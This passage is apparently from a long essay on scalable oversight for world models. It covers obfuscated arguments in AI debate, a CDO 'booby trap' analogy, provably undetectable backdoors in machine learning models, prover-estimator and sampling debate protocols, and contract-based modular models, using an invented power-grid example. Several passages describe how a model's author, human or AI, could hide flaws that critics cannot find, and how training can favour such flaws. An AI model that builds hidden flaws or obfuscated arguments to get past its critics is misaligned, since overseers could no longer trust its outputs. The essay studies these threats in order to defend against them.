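In the second row, the loss with a booby trap exceeds what the lemon classes would have been worth as good assets. This is possible because a product that passes its limit pays nothing for its good assets either. If the bank pools all-or-nothing products into another all-or-nothing product, the loss is close to zero with random pools and close to the entire payout with a booby trap.

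An honest bank also loses money, because buyers who can't rule out a booby trap offer less. Arora and colleagues work through an example with assumed valuations, in which the bank values a dollar of assets at 90 cents in cash. The bank loses about 2.3% of the portfolio's lemon-free value if buyers can check for traps and 8.5% if they can't. Refusing to sell would cost it 9%. Debate has the same problem with completeness, because a judge who can't rule out hidden flaws has to distrust good models too.

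Buyers may be unable to find the trap even after losing their money. If lemons always default, buyers can identify them from the results. But suppose that default rates range from 20% to 80% in good classes and from 50% to 80% in lemon classes. Half of the good classes then look like lemons, which can hide the trap. Arora and colleagues prove a version of this in a modified model, under a further assumption about how hard the search is.

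Buyers can avoid the problem if the bank has to follow rules when it builds its products. *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2019) requires the bank to use a prescribed network but lets it choose which asset goes where. Checking an arbitrary network for dense subgraphs appears to be infeasible, but mathematicians can construct networks, called expander graphs, that provably have none. The buyer then only has to check that the bank used the prescribed network. Suppose each asset goes into 20 products, and every small group of assets reaches at least 19 different products per asset. The bank's choice of placement can then cause at most 10% of the damage given by a crude estimate, which assumes that every lemon does as much damage as possible. Zuckerman's proof also covers assets that depend on shared conditions, such as the state of the housing market. The proof limits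 only the harm from placement, so a portfolio made up entirely of lemons is still a bad purchase.

Arora and colleagues also announce a different kind of resistant product, whose payout doesn't depend on a simple sum of defaults. To affect the payout, the bank would have to plant so many lemons that known algorithms might find them.

The CDO result is a warning about world models, but it doesn't prove that they have the same problem. It shows that a fault can be infeasible to find even when the entire structure is public and everyone agrees on the probabilities. A dishonest grid modeler could similarly use slightly optimistic estimates wherever they reinforce one another, but nobody has shown that finding such a pattern would be as hard as finding a planted dense subgraph. The critic can also examine individual modules, whereas buyers in the CDO model cannot test an asset. On the other hand,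 Zuckerman's remedy would be hard to copy, because nobody can prescribe an expander graph for a grid that engineers have already built.

### Deliberate concealment and honest error

The bank knows where its lemons are and chooses where to put them. Similarly, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a machine learning model can hide some kinds of flaw in it that no efficient inspector can detect. Dalrymple and colleagues mention hidden flaws of this type as one reason not to rely on testing AI systems. The same concern would apply to a world model if it were a neural network from an untrusted author, but it doesn't automatically carry over to a model written in readable code.

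Most errors in a world model could be honest ones. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang and colleagues distinguish failures that arise without an attacker, such as those due to incomplete data, from failures that somebody causes deliberately. They note that the evidence sometimes doesn't show which kind occurred. The hardness results on CDOs and machine learning apply only to deliberate errors, because both require someone to choose where the error is hidden. Nobody chooses the location of an honest mistake, so it could easily be somewhere that a routine check would reveal it.

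Once critics have removed every error they can find, however, the remaining errors are the ones they tend to miss. Training could strengthen this effect, because rewarding an author whenever the critics find nothing favours authors whose flaws escape those critics, whether or not any author intends to deceive. Similarly, the author of an obfuscated argument doesn't know where the flaw is, but has chosen an argument in which its opponent can't find it.

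### What a critic can do with a model

Critics of a model have tools that critics of an argument lack. In the ten-round debate over the grid, a critic that knew only that a flaw existed had to guess which half of the remaining modules contained it. With meter data, the critic can take the power flows recorded at the boundary between two halves of the grid, feed them into each half of the model separately, and see which half's output doesn't match the record. If a single module is at fault, ten such comparisons will isolate it.

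The critic can therefore work like Duhem's watchmaker, but only if it has measurements at every boundary, taken under conditions that expose the flaw. For the relay module, those conditions occur on rare cold nights.

A critic can also run a model on situations that have never happened, such as forty relays failing at −20°C. A program run twice on the same inputs and random numbers gives the same result, whereas a debater may shift the meaning of a word when challenged. The critic can also replace a module with the most pessimistic version that experts find plausible, then run the verifier again. Doing this for every module takes 1,024 runs. If only 60 of the replacements change the verdict, a flaw in a single module is probably in one of those 60 modules, so the critic has far fewer to search.

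This method has two gaps. First, some errors matter only in combination, and the grid model has 523,776 pairs of modules and about 178 million groups of three. Second, the pessimistic version of a module has to include the actual problem. For example, a version of the relay module that raised failure rates but still treated failures as independent could pass the verifier while the real danger remained.

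### Errors that a proof checker cannot see

World models are harder to criticise than arguments in another respect. The prime-counting debate ends with a single number, which the judge can test. A debate about the grid might end with the claim that relays fail independently at −20°C, which the judge can understand without knowing whether it is true. Settling it may take several winters of measurements, or an accident that everyone is trying to prevent. A proof checker can't settle it, because it only establishes what follows from the claim. The critic can therefore find the flaw and still fail to convince the judge.

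A model can also be wrong because it leaves something out. Suppose all the relays run the same software, and no module represents it. Every equation might be accurate for the equipment it describes, so the critic has no faulty line to point to and must think of the missing software on its own. Kolly and Segerie acknowledge this limit in their account of Dalrymple's plan. The plan's mathematics can calculate the worst case among several competing models, but it doesn't solve the problem of facts nobody has considered.

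One of their readers asked whether a formal world model would have to include every undiscovered security hole in the software it covers. Another suggested making the model conservative instead, so that training would penalise any action that might exploit such a hole. This could work without a list of the holes, as long as the modeller remembers that software can have them. But each such allowance loosens the final bound, and the verifier may end up unable to approve any useful controller.

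### Dalrymple's response

Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems* refers to the obfuscated arguments problem under the heading "Superintelligence can fool human supervisors". He proposes that people audit formal specifications instead of judging whether a plan's apparent consequences look good. They would review simulated consequences only to find safety requirements they had forgotten to write down. He argues that the usual cause of misleading outputs would be absent because nobody would be training the system to win human approval.

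That is a good answer for plans. A superintelligent system that proposes a controller would have to supply a proof, and a sound checker would reject a false proof however persuasively it was written. Replying to a reader who doubted that verification could work on such large models, Dalrymple says that bounds can be sound relative to the model even if they are too loose to be useful. If the bounds were that loose, the controller would never leave its secure environment, and the result would be "a flop rather than a foom", meaning a disappointment instead of a runaway AI.

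Neither reply covers the case where a bound is validly proved in a false model. Under Dalrymple's plan, AI systems of roughly human level would still write much of the model. If approval by people or AI critics decides which model the verifier uses, approval is again the target, at an earlier stage. Because these systems would be only modestly capable, there would be some protection against deliberate deception. But the debaters in Barnes and Christiano's physics experiments were human, and they still built obfuscated arguments.

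Dalrymple tells the same reader that a framework for assembling large world models from smaller parts is potentially "the hard part" of AI safety. Kolly and Segerie describe a version of this in which the model grows by small patches, each simple enough for one expert in the field to understand fully. That would help with errors inside a patch but less with the relays, because forty experts could each approve the settings for one district without any of them having to ask whether a single cold night could disable the relays in all forty.

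## The case for changing what the critic has to show

In a recursive debate, a critic must keep choosing the faulty branch of the argument until the judge reaches the error. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving, Georgios Piliouras and several co-authors think the problem is this rule rather than critique itself. A critic often has useful knowledge, such as that a conclusion is false or that an argument depends on too many doubtful steps, but can't use it under this rule. Since 2023 they have worked on protocols that require something the critic can provide.

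### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's first protocol, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), removed recursion and put the extra work on the author. Alice, the author, writes out every step of her argument in a form a person could check. Bob, the critic, points to one step he says is wrong. The judge decides the debate by reading only that step and the few earlier steps it depends on.

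Alice can't hide an error this way, because the protocol assumes that both debaters can predict how a person would judge any single step. An honest Bob can therefore check each step until he finds the bad one. If the argument has T steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T, and the number of questions put to people doesn't depend on T. Both results hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because the honest debater and the judge both need only limited effort.

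Human judgement is often uncertain, and a second version of the protocol allows for this. In the paper's example, a researcher asks an AI system whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The system has to collect studies, drop those with clear methodological flaws and analyse the rest. People will disagree about which flaws are clear, so Alice gives a probability for each judgement, such as a 75% chance that a human rater would find a flaw in a particular study. If Bob objects, the judge asks many raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

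Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long argument. The theorem for uncertain judgements therefore requires that any change in the individual probabilities shifts the probability of the conclusion by at most K times as much. The average answer in a survey easily meets this condition, since it hardly moves if a few people change their minds, but whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even does not, because one person can flip the result. The amount of human judgement required grows with the square of K but not with the length of the argument. Even when K is 1, though, the constants in the published protocol call for about 20 million human answers to settle one disputed step.

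In a version without uncertainty, the judge has very little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a computation done by a circuit of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to a wrong one. The judge has to read at most three bits more than the base-2 logarithm of the number of gates, which is about 33 bits for a billion gates. This result shows only that the judge's reading time need not be the obstacle, because it assumes all-powerful debaters, and an ordinary critic would still have to check a billion gates.

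### Why the full argument may be too long

Doubly-efficient debate works only if Alice can write the whole argument down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why she may be unable to, even when she reached her conclusion quickly. An AI system's reasoning and a person's judgement are both computations, and computer scientists generally believe that any reasonable computer can simulate any other with only a polynomial slowdown, but that slowdown can be enormous. If the AI system needs a million steps to reach its answer, and each breaks down into a million steps that a person can check, the full transcript has a trillion steps.

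Alice can write two million steps instead of a trillion if she writes out only her own million and breaks down just the one that Bob disputes, but this works only if Bob can tell which step is wrong. Her steps may include questions to which neither debater knows the answer. If Alice answers all of them confidently and is wrong about exactly one, Bob won't know which to dispute. To be sure of finding the error, he has to break down all of them, which again takes a trillion steps.

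Bob could defend himself by testing Alice on a similar problem that he has already solved, but this works only for some kinds of problem. For example, nobody can feasibly work backwards from the output of a cryptographic hash function to an input that produces it. If the problem is to find such an input and Bob may choose the output, he can pick an input, compute its output and use that as his test, but if the rules fix the output in advance, he can't produce a solved example without doing the hard search himself. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* left open which problems allow such tests.

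### Prover-estimator debate

The next protocol is recursive again, but Bob no longer has to choose a branch. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call Alice the prover and Bob the estimator. Alice splits her claim into parts, Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true, and Alice then has to find fault with his estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob to a code reviewer who can't find the bug but can see where bugs are likely and ask for more tests.

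Alice begins by stating whether the main claim is true or false, and Bob gives a probability that it is true. Each round then goes as follows.

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how their truth is connected. He can say, for example, that exactly one of them is false and that it could be any of them.
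4. A trusted random process draws a set of true-or-false answers from Bob's probabilities. The rules determine whether the current claim would be true if these answers were correct.
5. Alice gains if this result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and she loses if it differs in the other direction. The amount depends on the size of the difference. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.
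6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the next round is about that.

In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

Suppose Bob gives a 60% chance that the northern half of the grid model is sound, and Alice says this is too low. She splits that half into parts, and Bob's probabilities for the parts imply a 90% chance that the whole half is sound. On average, Alice gains 0.3 times the stake for that round. If she had said 60% was too high, she would have lost the same amount. Bob therefore has to be consistent from one round to the next, and Alice can profit from his errors only if she knows their direction.

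The stakes rise each round by a factor of ρ, which reflects how robust Alice's argument has to be. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels of splitting, agreement on the first answer is worth 1/256, and the later stakes are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Bob might do well in the early rounds by giving false probabilities that are consistent with each other. Eventually he has to change them or face the human judge, and an honest Alice then wins back more than she has lost.

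Now suppose Alice is using an obfuscated argument. One of her q subclaims is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 1/q chance of being false. His numbers correctly imply that the main claim is false. Alice has to pick a subclaim to pursue, probably a true one, but Bob has already given it a 1 − 1/q probability of being true, so he is off by only 1/q. If Alice hides the error in the same way in the next round, he is off by at most 1/q².

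In the invented grid, Alice could divide the 1,024 modules into quarters, then divide one of those quarters into quarters, and so on for five rounds until one module is left. If one module is at fault, Bob gives each quarter a 1 in 4 chance of containing it, each sixteenth a 1 in 16 chance, and so on down to 1 in 1,024 for each module. If the judge finds that Alice's chosen module is sound, Bob's estimate is off by less than 0.1 percentage points. If the judge finds that module faulty, Alice loses nearly the whole stake. Averaged over both outcomes, she gains nothing.

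### What the theorems guarantee

Bob's task is easy when all he knows is that exactly one subclaim is false. In general, the subclaims could be hard questions about which he has partial and uneven knowledge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the probabilities he assigns them don't have to be close to the truth, as long as Alice can't tell them from the truth in any way that benefits her.

The proof constructs such a Bob step by step, starting with one who considers every combination of answers equally likely. If Alice's strategy can exploit his errors by more than some small amount δ on average, the proof changes his probabilities slightly in the direction that removes her advantage. After at most roughly 2^q/δ² changes, she can no longer exploit his errors by more than δ on average. The resulting Bob consults Alice's strategy many times, but he never has to solve the hard subclaims.

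The completeness theorem assumes that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim in her argument correctly and that the argument is ρ-stable, a condition on how easily errors spread. With d levels of splitting, she can then earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however dishonest or powerful Bob is. If each assumption fails on at most a fraction γ of questions, the guarantee still covers at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of them.

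The soundness theorem concerns any Alice, honest or not. For every strategy she might use, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to

(the share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η can be as small as desired. This Bob is a circuit whose size is at most proportional to q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question in bits and each gate can consult Alice's strategy.

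If Alice is always right, she can therefore earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), while if she is wrong about a tenth of the questions, she earns at most nine-tenths of that, plus η. Training that rewards the payoff should push her towards correct answers. If η is ε/ρ^(d+1), and the other conditions fail at most that often, Alice correctly answers a fraction greater than 1 − 5ε of the questions once neither debater can noticeably increase their payoff.

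The formula gives only an upper limit on Bob's computation, and that limit is large. For the grid, with four-way splits, five levels, ρ equal to 4, a question of 1,000 bits and ε equal to 1%, it is about 7 × 10¹⁹ before constant factors. Checking all 1,024 modules would take far less computation. The formula is useful mainly for showing how the limit grows. If each split has a small, fixed number of subclaims and ρ is much smaller than that number, the limit grows more slowly than the length of the full written-out argument.

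There are other gaps between the theorem and a working critic. Each adjustment in the proof requires knowing the true answers, so nobody can carry out the construction. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and training would have to find him by some other means. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes the problem of finding natural assumptions under which a practical construction would be possible. Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows. In the theorem he can consult her strategy directly, which would be realistic if both were copies of the same model, but less so if Alice were much more capable.

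Both theorems also assume that the human judge's answers are correct. If people reliably make the same mistake about some kind of question, Alice can write her subclaims to lead the debate to such questions. AISI lists this as a major unsolved problem.

### Stability

Stability measures how much small chances of error in the subclaims can raise the chance of error in the claim they support. Suppose each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. The claim is ρ-stable if its own chance of being wrong is at most ρ times ε, for every value of ε and however the errors in the subclaims are correlated.

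Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with studies of a drug. Suppose that 400 of 600 studies find that the drug works, and that the claim is about what the majority find. To overturn the majority, about 100 of the 400 favourable studies, or a quarter, would have to be wrong. In the most damaging pattern, a random quarter of the favourable studies are wrong together. Each favourable study then has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, while the claim is certain to be wrong. The claim is therefore four times as likely to be wrong as each favourable study, so ρ is 4.

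A claim that needs all its subclaims to be true is much more fragile. If all 1,024 modules have to be right, the most damaging pattern of errors is one wrong module chosen at random. Each module then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of error, yet the claim is certainly false, so ρ is 1,024. Repeatedly dividing the modules into quarters doesn't help, because each split has a ρ of 4 and over five levels these multiply to 1,024.

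This definition dates from July 2026. The 2025 version of the paper defined stability differently, which caused an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of the paper's six authors, found and fixed the error. The old definition used conditional probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is true given how the others turned out. The new one uses marginal probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true without conditioning on the others.

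A subclaim's marginal and conditional probabilities can be very different. Suppose that all q subclaims are true, but a dishonest Bob says that exactly one of them, chosen at random, is false. Each of his marginal probabilities is off by only 1/q. But his claim implies that if all the other subclaims are true, the last one must be false, so his conditional probability for it is completely wrong. In the next round of the corrected protocol, Alice disputes the marginal probability, where his lie is hardest to see. A useful definition of stability therefore has to limit the damage that this kind of lie can do.

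The same Bob shows why the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. The soundness theorem doesn't require stability, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing by making her argument fragile. But an honest Alice with a fragile argument has no good answer to a Bob who says that one subclaim is false but he doesn't know which, because she can dispute only one subclaim and his estimate for it is off by just 1/q. An honest Bob would say the same about an obfuscated argument. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so Alice does badly in both. She can avoid this if she knows at least one stable argument for her claim, even if most of her arguments for it are unstable.

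"Safe" here means that making false claims brings no reward. A grid operator who can't get a true model accepted might still decide to run the controller, and the theorem does not protect against that.

Alice also has to be able to answer all the subclaims. Mathematicians can rewrite a problem with so much redundancy that any error shows up in many places, which in theory makes a fragile argument stable. But the rewritten subclaims may be questions that no debater can answer, in which case an honest Alice could not defend them.

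### A critic that only has to sample

The critic needs even less than estimates. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which Alice splits her claim and says which subclaims are true. Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive to errors, and Alice loses if he is right. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of her argument, and the debate moves on to it. At the end, the judge checks Alice's answer to the last subclaim.

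In one example, a statistical assumption counts as justified if most papers in a field are correct and support it. Alice might say that 66 of 99 papers do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 are wrong or don't support the assumption, so Bob has about a 26% chance of finding one by picking at random. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single bad one overturns the claim. Bob would have to check all 50, so the rules let him win by pointing out that the claim depends on every one of them.

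For other kinds of argument, Bob assigns a weight to each subclaim. He makes the total weight of all the subclaims as low as possible, while ensuring that any set of errors that would overturn the claim has a total weight of at least 1. That lowest total is ρ. If he then picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one that Alice has got wrong, even if he has no idea which subclaims are doubtful.

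A single debate over d levels catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, ρ is 4 and there are three levels, the full argument ends in 970,299 questions. One debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, and about 190 debates raise this to 95%.

The protocol of Li and colleagues also gives a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate. It works for each individual question, and each debater's best strategy is to follow the rules honestly, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, soundness holds on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy has to be tailored to Alice's. That guarantee is of limited use to an operator with one grid and one model.

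Li and colleagues also prove that other protocols can't do substantially better under the same assumptions. If debaters and judges can ask for human judgements but can't look inside the process that produces them, checking an argument requires a number of judgements that grows in proportion to ρ^d, even if the critic is honest and can see the entire argument. A claim that needs all 1,024 modules to be right therefore takes on the order of 1,024 judgements. They consider it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement to get around this, but leave open whether a protocol could make better use of the critic's own knowledge.

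A critic may not be necessary for sufficiently robust arguments. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives a method for a single AI system to prove the result of a computation to a much weaker judge, provided the result holds even if a small share of the human judgements it uses are wrong. Unlike the debates, this method needs everyone to agree at the start on a complete description of the computation.

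### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, whose physics debates had exposed the problem, was impressed by the mathematics in the 2025 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. But she did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also found the title a little misleading. The July 2026 version keeps the title, though its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

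Barnes said she had always seen the problem as one of completeness. A judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but this rejects many honest arguments. Prover-estimator debate also rejects many honest arguments, and she did not believe it solved her original physics examples.

She saw two ways debate might still work. One is that obfuscated arguments may rarely matter in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most false claims or because honest debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument for what they know. The honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better if they had used more independent lines of evidence. But there are likely exceptions, such as an AI system that has learned to translate a language from untranslated text alone. It might know that a translation is right without having a compact argument for it.

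The other possibility is a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would recognise a faulty branch if there were one. Mathematicians have concepts that let them quickly assess each part of a proof that a fast primality test works, but nobody has similar concepts for assessing Alice's claims about factors. Such a protocol would accept the primality proof and reject Alice's argument, whereas a rule based only on stability would reject both.

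One reply accepted that the problem concerned only completeness, but suggested that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not realised this, so the result should still change their minds. The authors agreed with Barnes that experiments were now important. They hoped for more debates between people and for sets of questions designed to provoke obfuscated arguments, because the experiments since her original work had been too weak to detect the problem. According to a reply explaining the paper, the argument has to be stable and compact, and Alice has to know the right answers to her subclaims. Another comment suggested that an argument can be less stable if it is more compact, and that what matters is how quickly the judge gathers evidence about which debater is lying.

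The later lower bound supports Barnes on the main point. If the honest physics arguments needed almost every step to be right, no protocol of this kind can accept them with much less work than checking almost every step. But her fallback of ignoring suspicious arguments depends on knowing which ones are suspicious, and the judges in her experiments could not tell. Stability replaces their suspicion with a test of an argument's structure, which they can apply before they know whether any of the argument is true.

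### What the grid's author would have to supply

None of these papers deals with world models, so applying their protocols to the invented grid takes some inference. The protocols most clearly help a critic that can tell the model is wrong, because its outage total is too low, but can't identify a faulty module. That critic can now spread its doubt over all 1,024 modules and defeat the author's claim without guessing which module to report.

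In return, the author has to make a claim that stays true despite a few errors. Suppose that a large blackout requires ten failures in a row, and that each of the ten probabilities in the model is either right or half what it should be. If the verifier has proved a risk of 1 in 1,500 a year, one such error makes the true risk 1 in 750, above the limit of 1 in 1,000. The claim has a ρ of 10. If the proven risk is 1 in 20,000, four errors make the true risk only 1 in 1,250, and it takes five to exceed the limit. The claim then has a ρ of 2, and if it is false, a critic that picks one of the ten probabilities at random has at least a 50% chance of finding an error.

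The author would therefore have to supply a wide safety margin, which probably means a more cautious and expensive controller. A model that was right in every detail would still fail if the grid it described had little margin. If the true risk were 1 in 1,500, for example, the protocol would treat the correct model like a flawed one with the same structure. How many real safety claims have enough margin is a separate question.

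Each of the ten probabilities also needs support that doesn't depend on a single source. For the chance that many relays fail together, the author could offer outage records, tests in a cold chamber, maintenance reports and the experience of neighbouring grids. If there are nine pieces of evidence, six of which support the estimate, and the majority decides, then it takes two errors to overturn the estimate, and ρ is 3. But the pieces could share a weakness. If all the records come from mild winters, a judge who examines any one of them may find nothing wrong with it. AISI notes that it is hard to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent, and that people who miss a connection will become overconfident.

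Some claims are hard to support this way. The whole model depends on the claim that its 1,024 modules leave out nothing important, such as the software that all the relays run. AISI expects most real computations to contain at least one unstable point like this. The prover-estimator theorems assume that everyone, including the estimator, knows the right answer at such points, which AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. Bob can at least express his doubt without naming the missing software. Alice would then need to give evidence that the list of modules is complete, perhaps by showing that the model includes the causes of every large blackout of the past fifty years. The judge would still learn little about any cause that has not yet produced a large blackout.

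Exact calculations are fragile too, but they don't have to be settled by debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. Guaranteed safe AI already divides the work this way, since the verifier checks everything that follows from the model. Debate would only have to address whether the model describes the grid accurately.

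Prover-estimator debate can also leave engineers unaware of a flaw that the critic has found. Suppose Bob does have the outage records from the night when forty relays failed. The protocol has no place for counterarguments, so he can't show them to the judge. He can only give the relay module a low probability, and Alice, who chooses where the debate goes next, can steer it elsewhere. Bob still wins, but nobody learns that the relays need attention. Under the rules of Li and colleagues, Bob picks the subclaim himself, so if he has found the flaw, he could skip random sampling and choose the flawed subclaim for the judge to examine.

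## The case for restricting how models may be built

The debate protocols accept whatever model the author submits and change what the critic has to show. A regulator could instead refuse to consider any model whose structure would make its flaws hard to locate. Researchers working on guaranteed safe AI already want models made of separate parts, mainly because a very large model is hard to build or verify in one piece. The idea that this structure would also defend against obfuscated arguments is an inference from their work.

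### Ten questions

Suppose a critic can decide, for any group of modules in the grid model, whether that group contains a flaw. It asks about 512 of the 1,024 modules. If the answer is yes, it searches those 512 the same way, and if the answer is no, it searches the other 512. After ten questions, one module is left. A million modules would take 20 questions and a billion would take 30. If there are several flaws, the critic can repair each one it finds and start again. Each flaw then takes 11 questions, including one to ask whether any are left.

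The answers don't have to be perfect. If each one is right 95% of the time, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises this to about 93%, if the errors are independent.

In the ten-round debate, the critic also had to name the faulty half each time, but it had no way to tell which one that was. If it could have done so in all ten rounds, it would have found the flaw. So if nobody can feasibly find the flaw, there must be at least one round in which nobody can feasibly tell which half is faulty. An obfuscated argument therefore needs parts that nobody can feasibly judge separately, and a rule against such parts would keep out obfuscated arguments.

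Alice's false claim that a huge number is prime has parts of this kind. A primality test can quickly show whether the number has any factors, but nobody knows a fast way to tell whether one lies in a given half of the range of possible factors. Anyone who had such a method could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range.

The grid's yearly outage total has the same weakness as the primality test, because it can't be used to check the northern half separately. Power flows metered where the two halves meet make that check possible. A single comparison can clear 512 modules at once, so this search also works for a claim that fails if any one module is wrong. The debate protocols would reject such a claim as unstable.

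### What a model would have to look like

Halving works only if a critic can answer the question about every group it might reach. In the grid model, each module therefore needs a contract that an engineer can check without the rest of the model. The contract for one district's relay module might be that when the temperature is above −25°C, the chance that the district's relays fail in any given hour is below 1 in 10,000. An engineer can compare that with outage records or with tests in a cold chamber. A contract requiring the module's failure rates to be accurate enough to produce the right yearly outage total would be useless, because checking it means running the other 1,023 modules. Contracts also have to be short, or an author could satisfy the rule by moving all of a module's complexity into its contract.

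Contracts need tolerances too. Otherwise, all 1,024 modules could share a small error that adds up to a large one, with no module clearly at fault. Suppose each contract allows an error of up to 5%, and the verifier proves the blackout limit for every combination of errors within that allowance. Then errors within the allowance can't overturn the conclusion, so if the conclusion is wrong, at least one module has exceeded 5% and broken its contract. The tolerance also has to be wide enough for someone to test.

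The modules can't depend on each other too much. To judge one half of the model, a critic needs a record of everything that passes between the halves. If every module exchanged data with every other, a split down the middle would cut 512 × 512 = 262,144 connections. If the modules were laid out like the squares of a 32-by-32 map and each exchanged data only with its immediate neighbours, the split would cut 32. Weather affects everything, but a single weather module can supply each district's temperature as a named input to the others.

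The verifier can also overlook dependence between failures when it combines probabilities. Dalrymple, Skalse and their co-authors give a standard example from safety engineering, in which two redundant components each fail at most one time in n. If the failures are independent, both components fail together at most one time in n². Suppose that each of forty districts has a true contract that limits its chance of failure to 1 in 10,000 per hour. Multiplying these limits gives a chance of 1 in 10¹⁶⁰ that all forty fail in the same hour. But the contracts would also be true if the same cold nights disabled all forty districts at once, and then the chance could be almost 1 in 10,000 per hour, or about once every 14 months.

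A sound rule for combining contracts has to use the larger figure, unless the model includes a separate premise that the districts fail independently once the temperature is known. This is much better than leaving the assumption hidden in a module's equations, because the author has to write the premise down and a critic can dispute it.

Module size matters because someone has to read the module that remains after the questions. If that module is a neural network with a billion parameters, the critic can identify it as wrong, but people may be unable to see why or to repair it. Limiting module size adds few questions. A model of 10 million lines, divided into modules of 10,000 lines, takes about 10 questions, and a model a thousand times larger, with modules of the same size, takes about 20.

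Modules should exchange only quantities that somebody can measure. Suppose a control room module passes a score for the operators' alertness to a module that predicts how quickly they reroute power. If the operators are slower than predicted, either the score was too high or the second module overestimated how quickly alert operators work, and nobody can measure alertness to find out which. The modeler could replace the score with the time between an alarm and the first response, which a control room can log.

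Finally, each module needs a derivation, a record of how the author got from the evidence to the equations. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 looks the same whether it comes from forty winters of data or from five mild ones. The derivation would show which winters the author used and how the author fitted the rate to them. A critic could repeat the calculation and easily show a judge any difference in the result.

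These rules help less when the model leaves something out. If no module represents the software that all the relays run, every module might meet its contract, and the search would find no faulty module. The critic would at least learn to look at the premises connecting the modules. A premise that the districts fail independently would be false here, though the critic might not yet know why.

### Contracts and assume-guarantee reasoning

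Computer scientists already have a method for combining contracts like these, called assume-guarantee reasoning. Capucci and Myers (2026) trace it to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, a theoretical paper funded by ARIA. A component can rarely meet its specification in every possible environment, so each one comes with an assumption about its environment and a guarantee about its observable behaviour. The guarantee has to hold whenever the assumption does.

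In their basic version, a component has a state, receives inputs and produces outputs. Its contract specifies which states are safe, what it assumes about the inputs and what it guarantees about the outputs. The component meets the contract if two statements are true:

- If the state is safe and the input meets the assumption, the next state is also safe.
- If the state is safe, the output meets the guarantee.

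In a small example, one module calculates the temperature of a power line that crosses a wooded valley. Each hour, the new temperature is the average of the old temperature and a second number, which is the air temperature plus one degree for every 20 amps of current. The module assumes that the air is no warmer than 35°C and the current no higher than 800 amps. It counts a line temperature of up to 75°C as safe and guarantees that it will report a temperature no higher than that. The first condition holds because the second number is at most 35 + 40 = 75, and the average of two numbers no higher than 75 is also no higher than 75. The second condition holds because the module reports its own state.

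Another module calculates how far the line sags. It assumes that the line is no hotter than 80°C and guarantees that the line stays at least a metre above the trees. To join the two, an engineer only has to check that 75 is no more than 80. The pair then has its own contract, which guarantees that the line stays at least a metre above the trees if the air is no warmer than 35°C and the current is no higher than 800 amps. Nobody has to open either module again, and the pair can join a larger group in the same way. Repeating this process could give a group of 512 modules a contract that a critic can test.

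If the line touches a tree on a day when the air and current are within their limits, a thermometer on the line shows what went wrong. A reading above 75°C means the temperature module is wrong, and a reading of 80°C or below means the sag module is wrong.

Capucci and Myers prove that this way of combining contracts works for any number of components connected in any pattern, as long as the connections pass the same kind of check. Their framework also covers components that behave randomly or are described by differential equations. Another rule lets an engineer verify a simplified version of a component and apply the result to the detailed version, if the simplified version correctly tracks the detailed one's behaviour. The paper sets out the mathematics and leaves software that uses it to future work.

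In contract-based design, engineers write the contracts before they build the components. Different teams can then work separately, and an operator can replace a component without verifying the whole system again, as long as the new component assumes no more and guarantees no less than the old one. For a world model, the same practice would let an author correct the relay module without invalidating the rest of the proof.

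Reasoning from contracts can fail when the contracts depend on each other in a circle. For example, one module might guarantee normal voltage if the frequency is normal, while another guarantees normal frequency if the voltage is normal. Both contracts would still be true if neither quantity were normal, because neither guarantee would apply. The two contracts alone therefore don't establish that both quantities stay normal.

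The usual remedy is to separate cause and effect in time. Under the conditions above, a module's output depends on its present state, and an input affects only its next state. If both modules start in safe states, both outputs are normal at the first step. Each module then receives a normal input, so both states are safe at the next step. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

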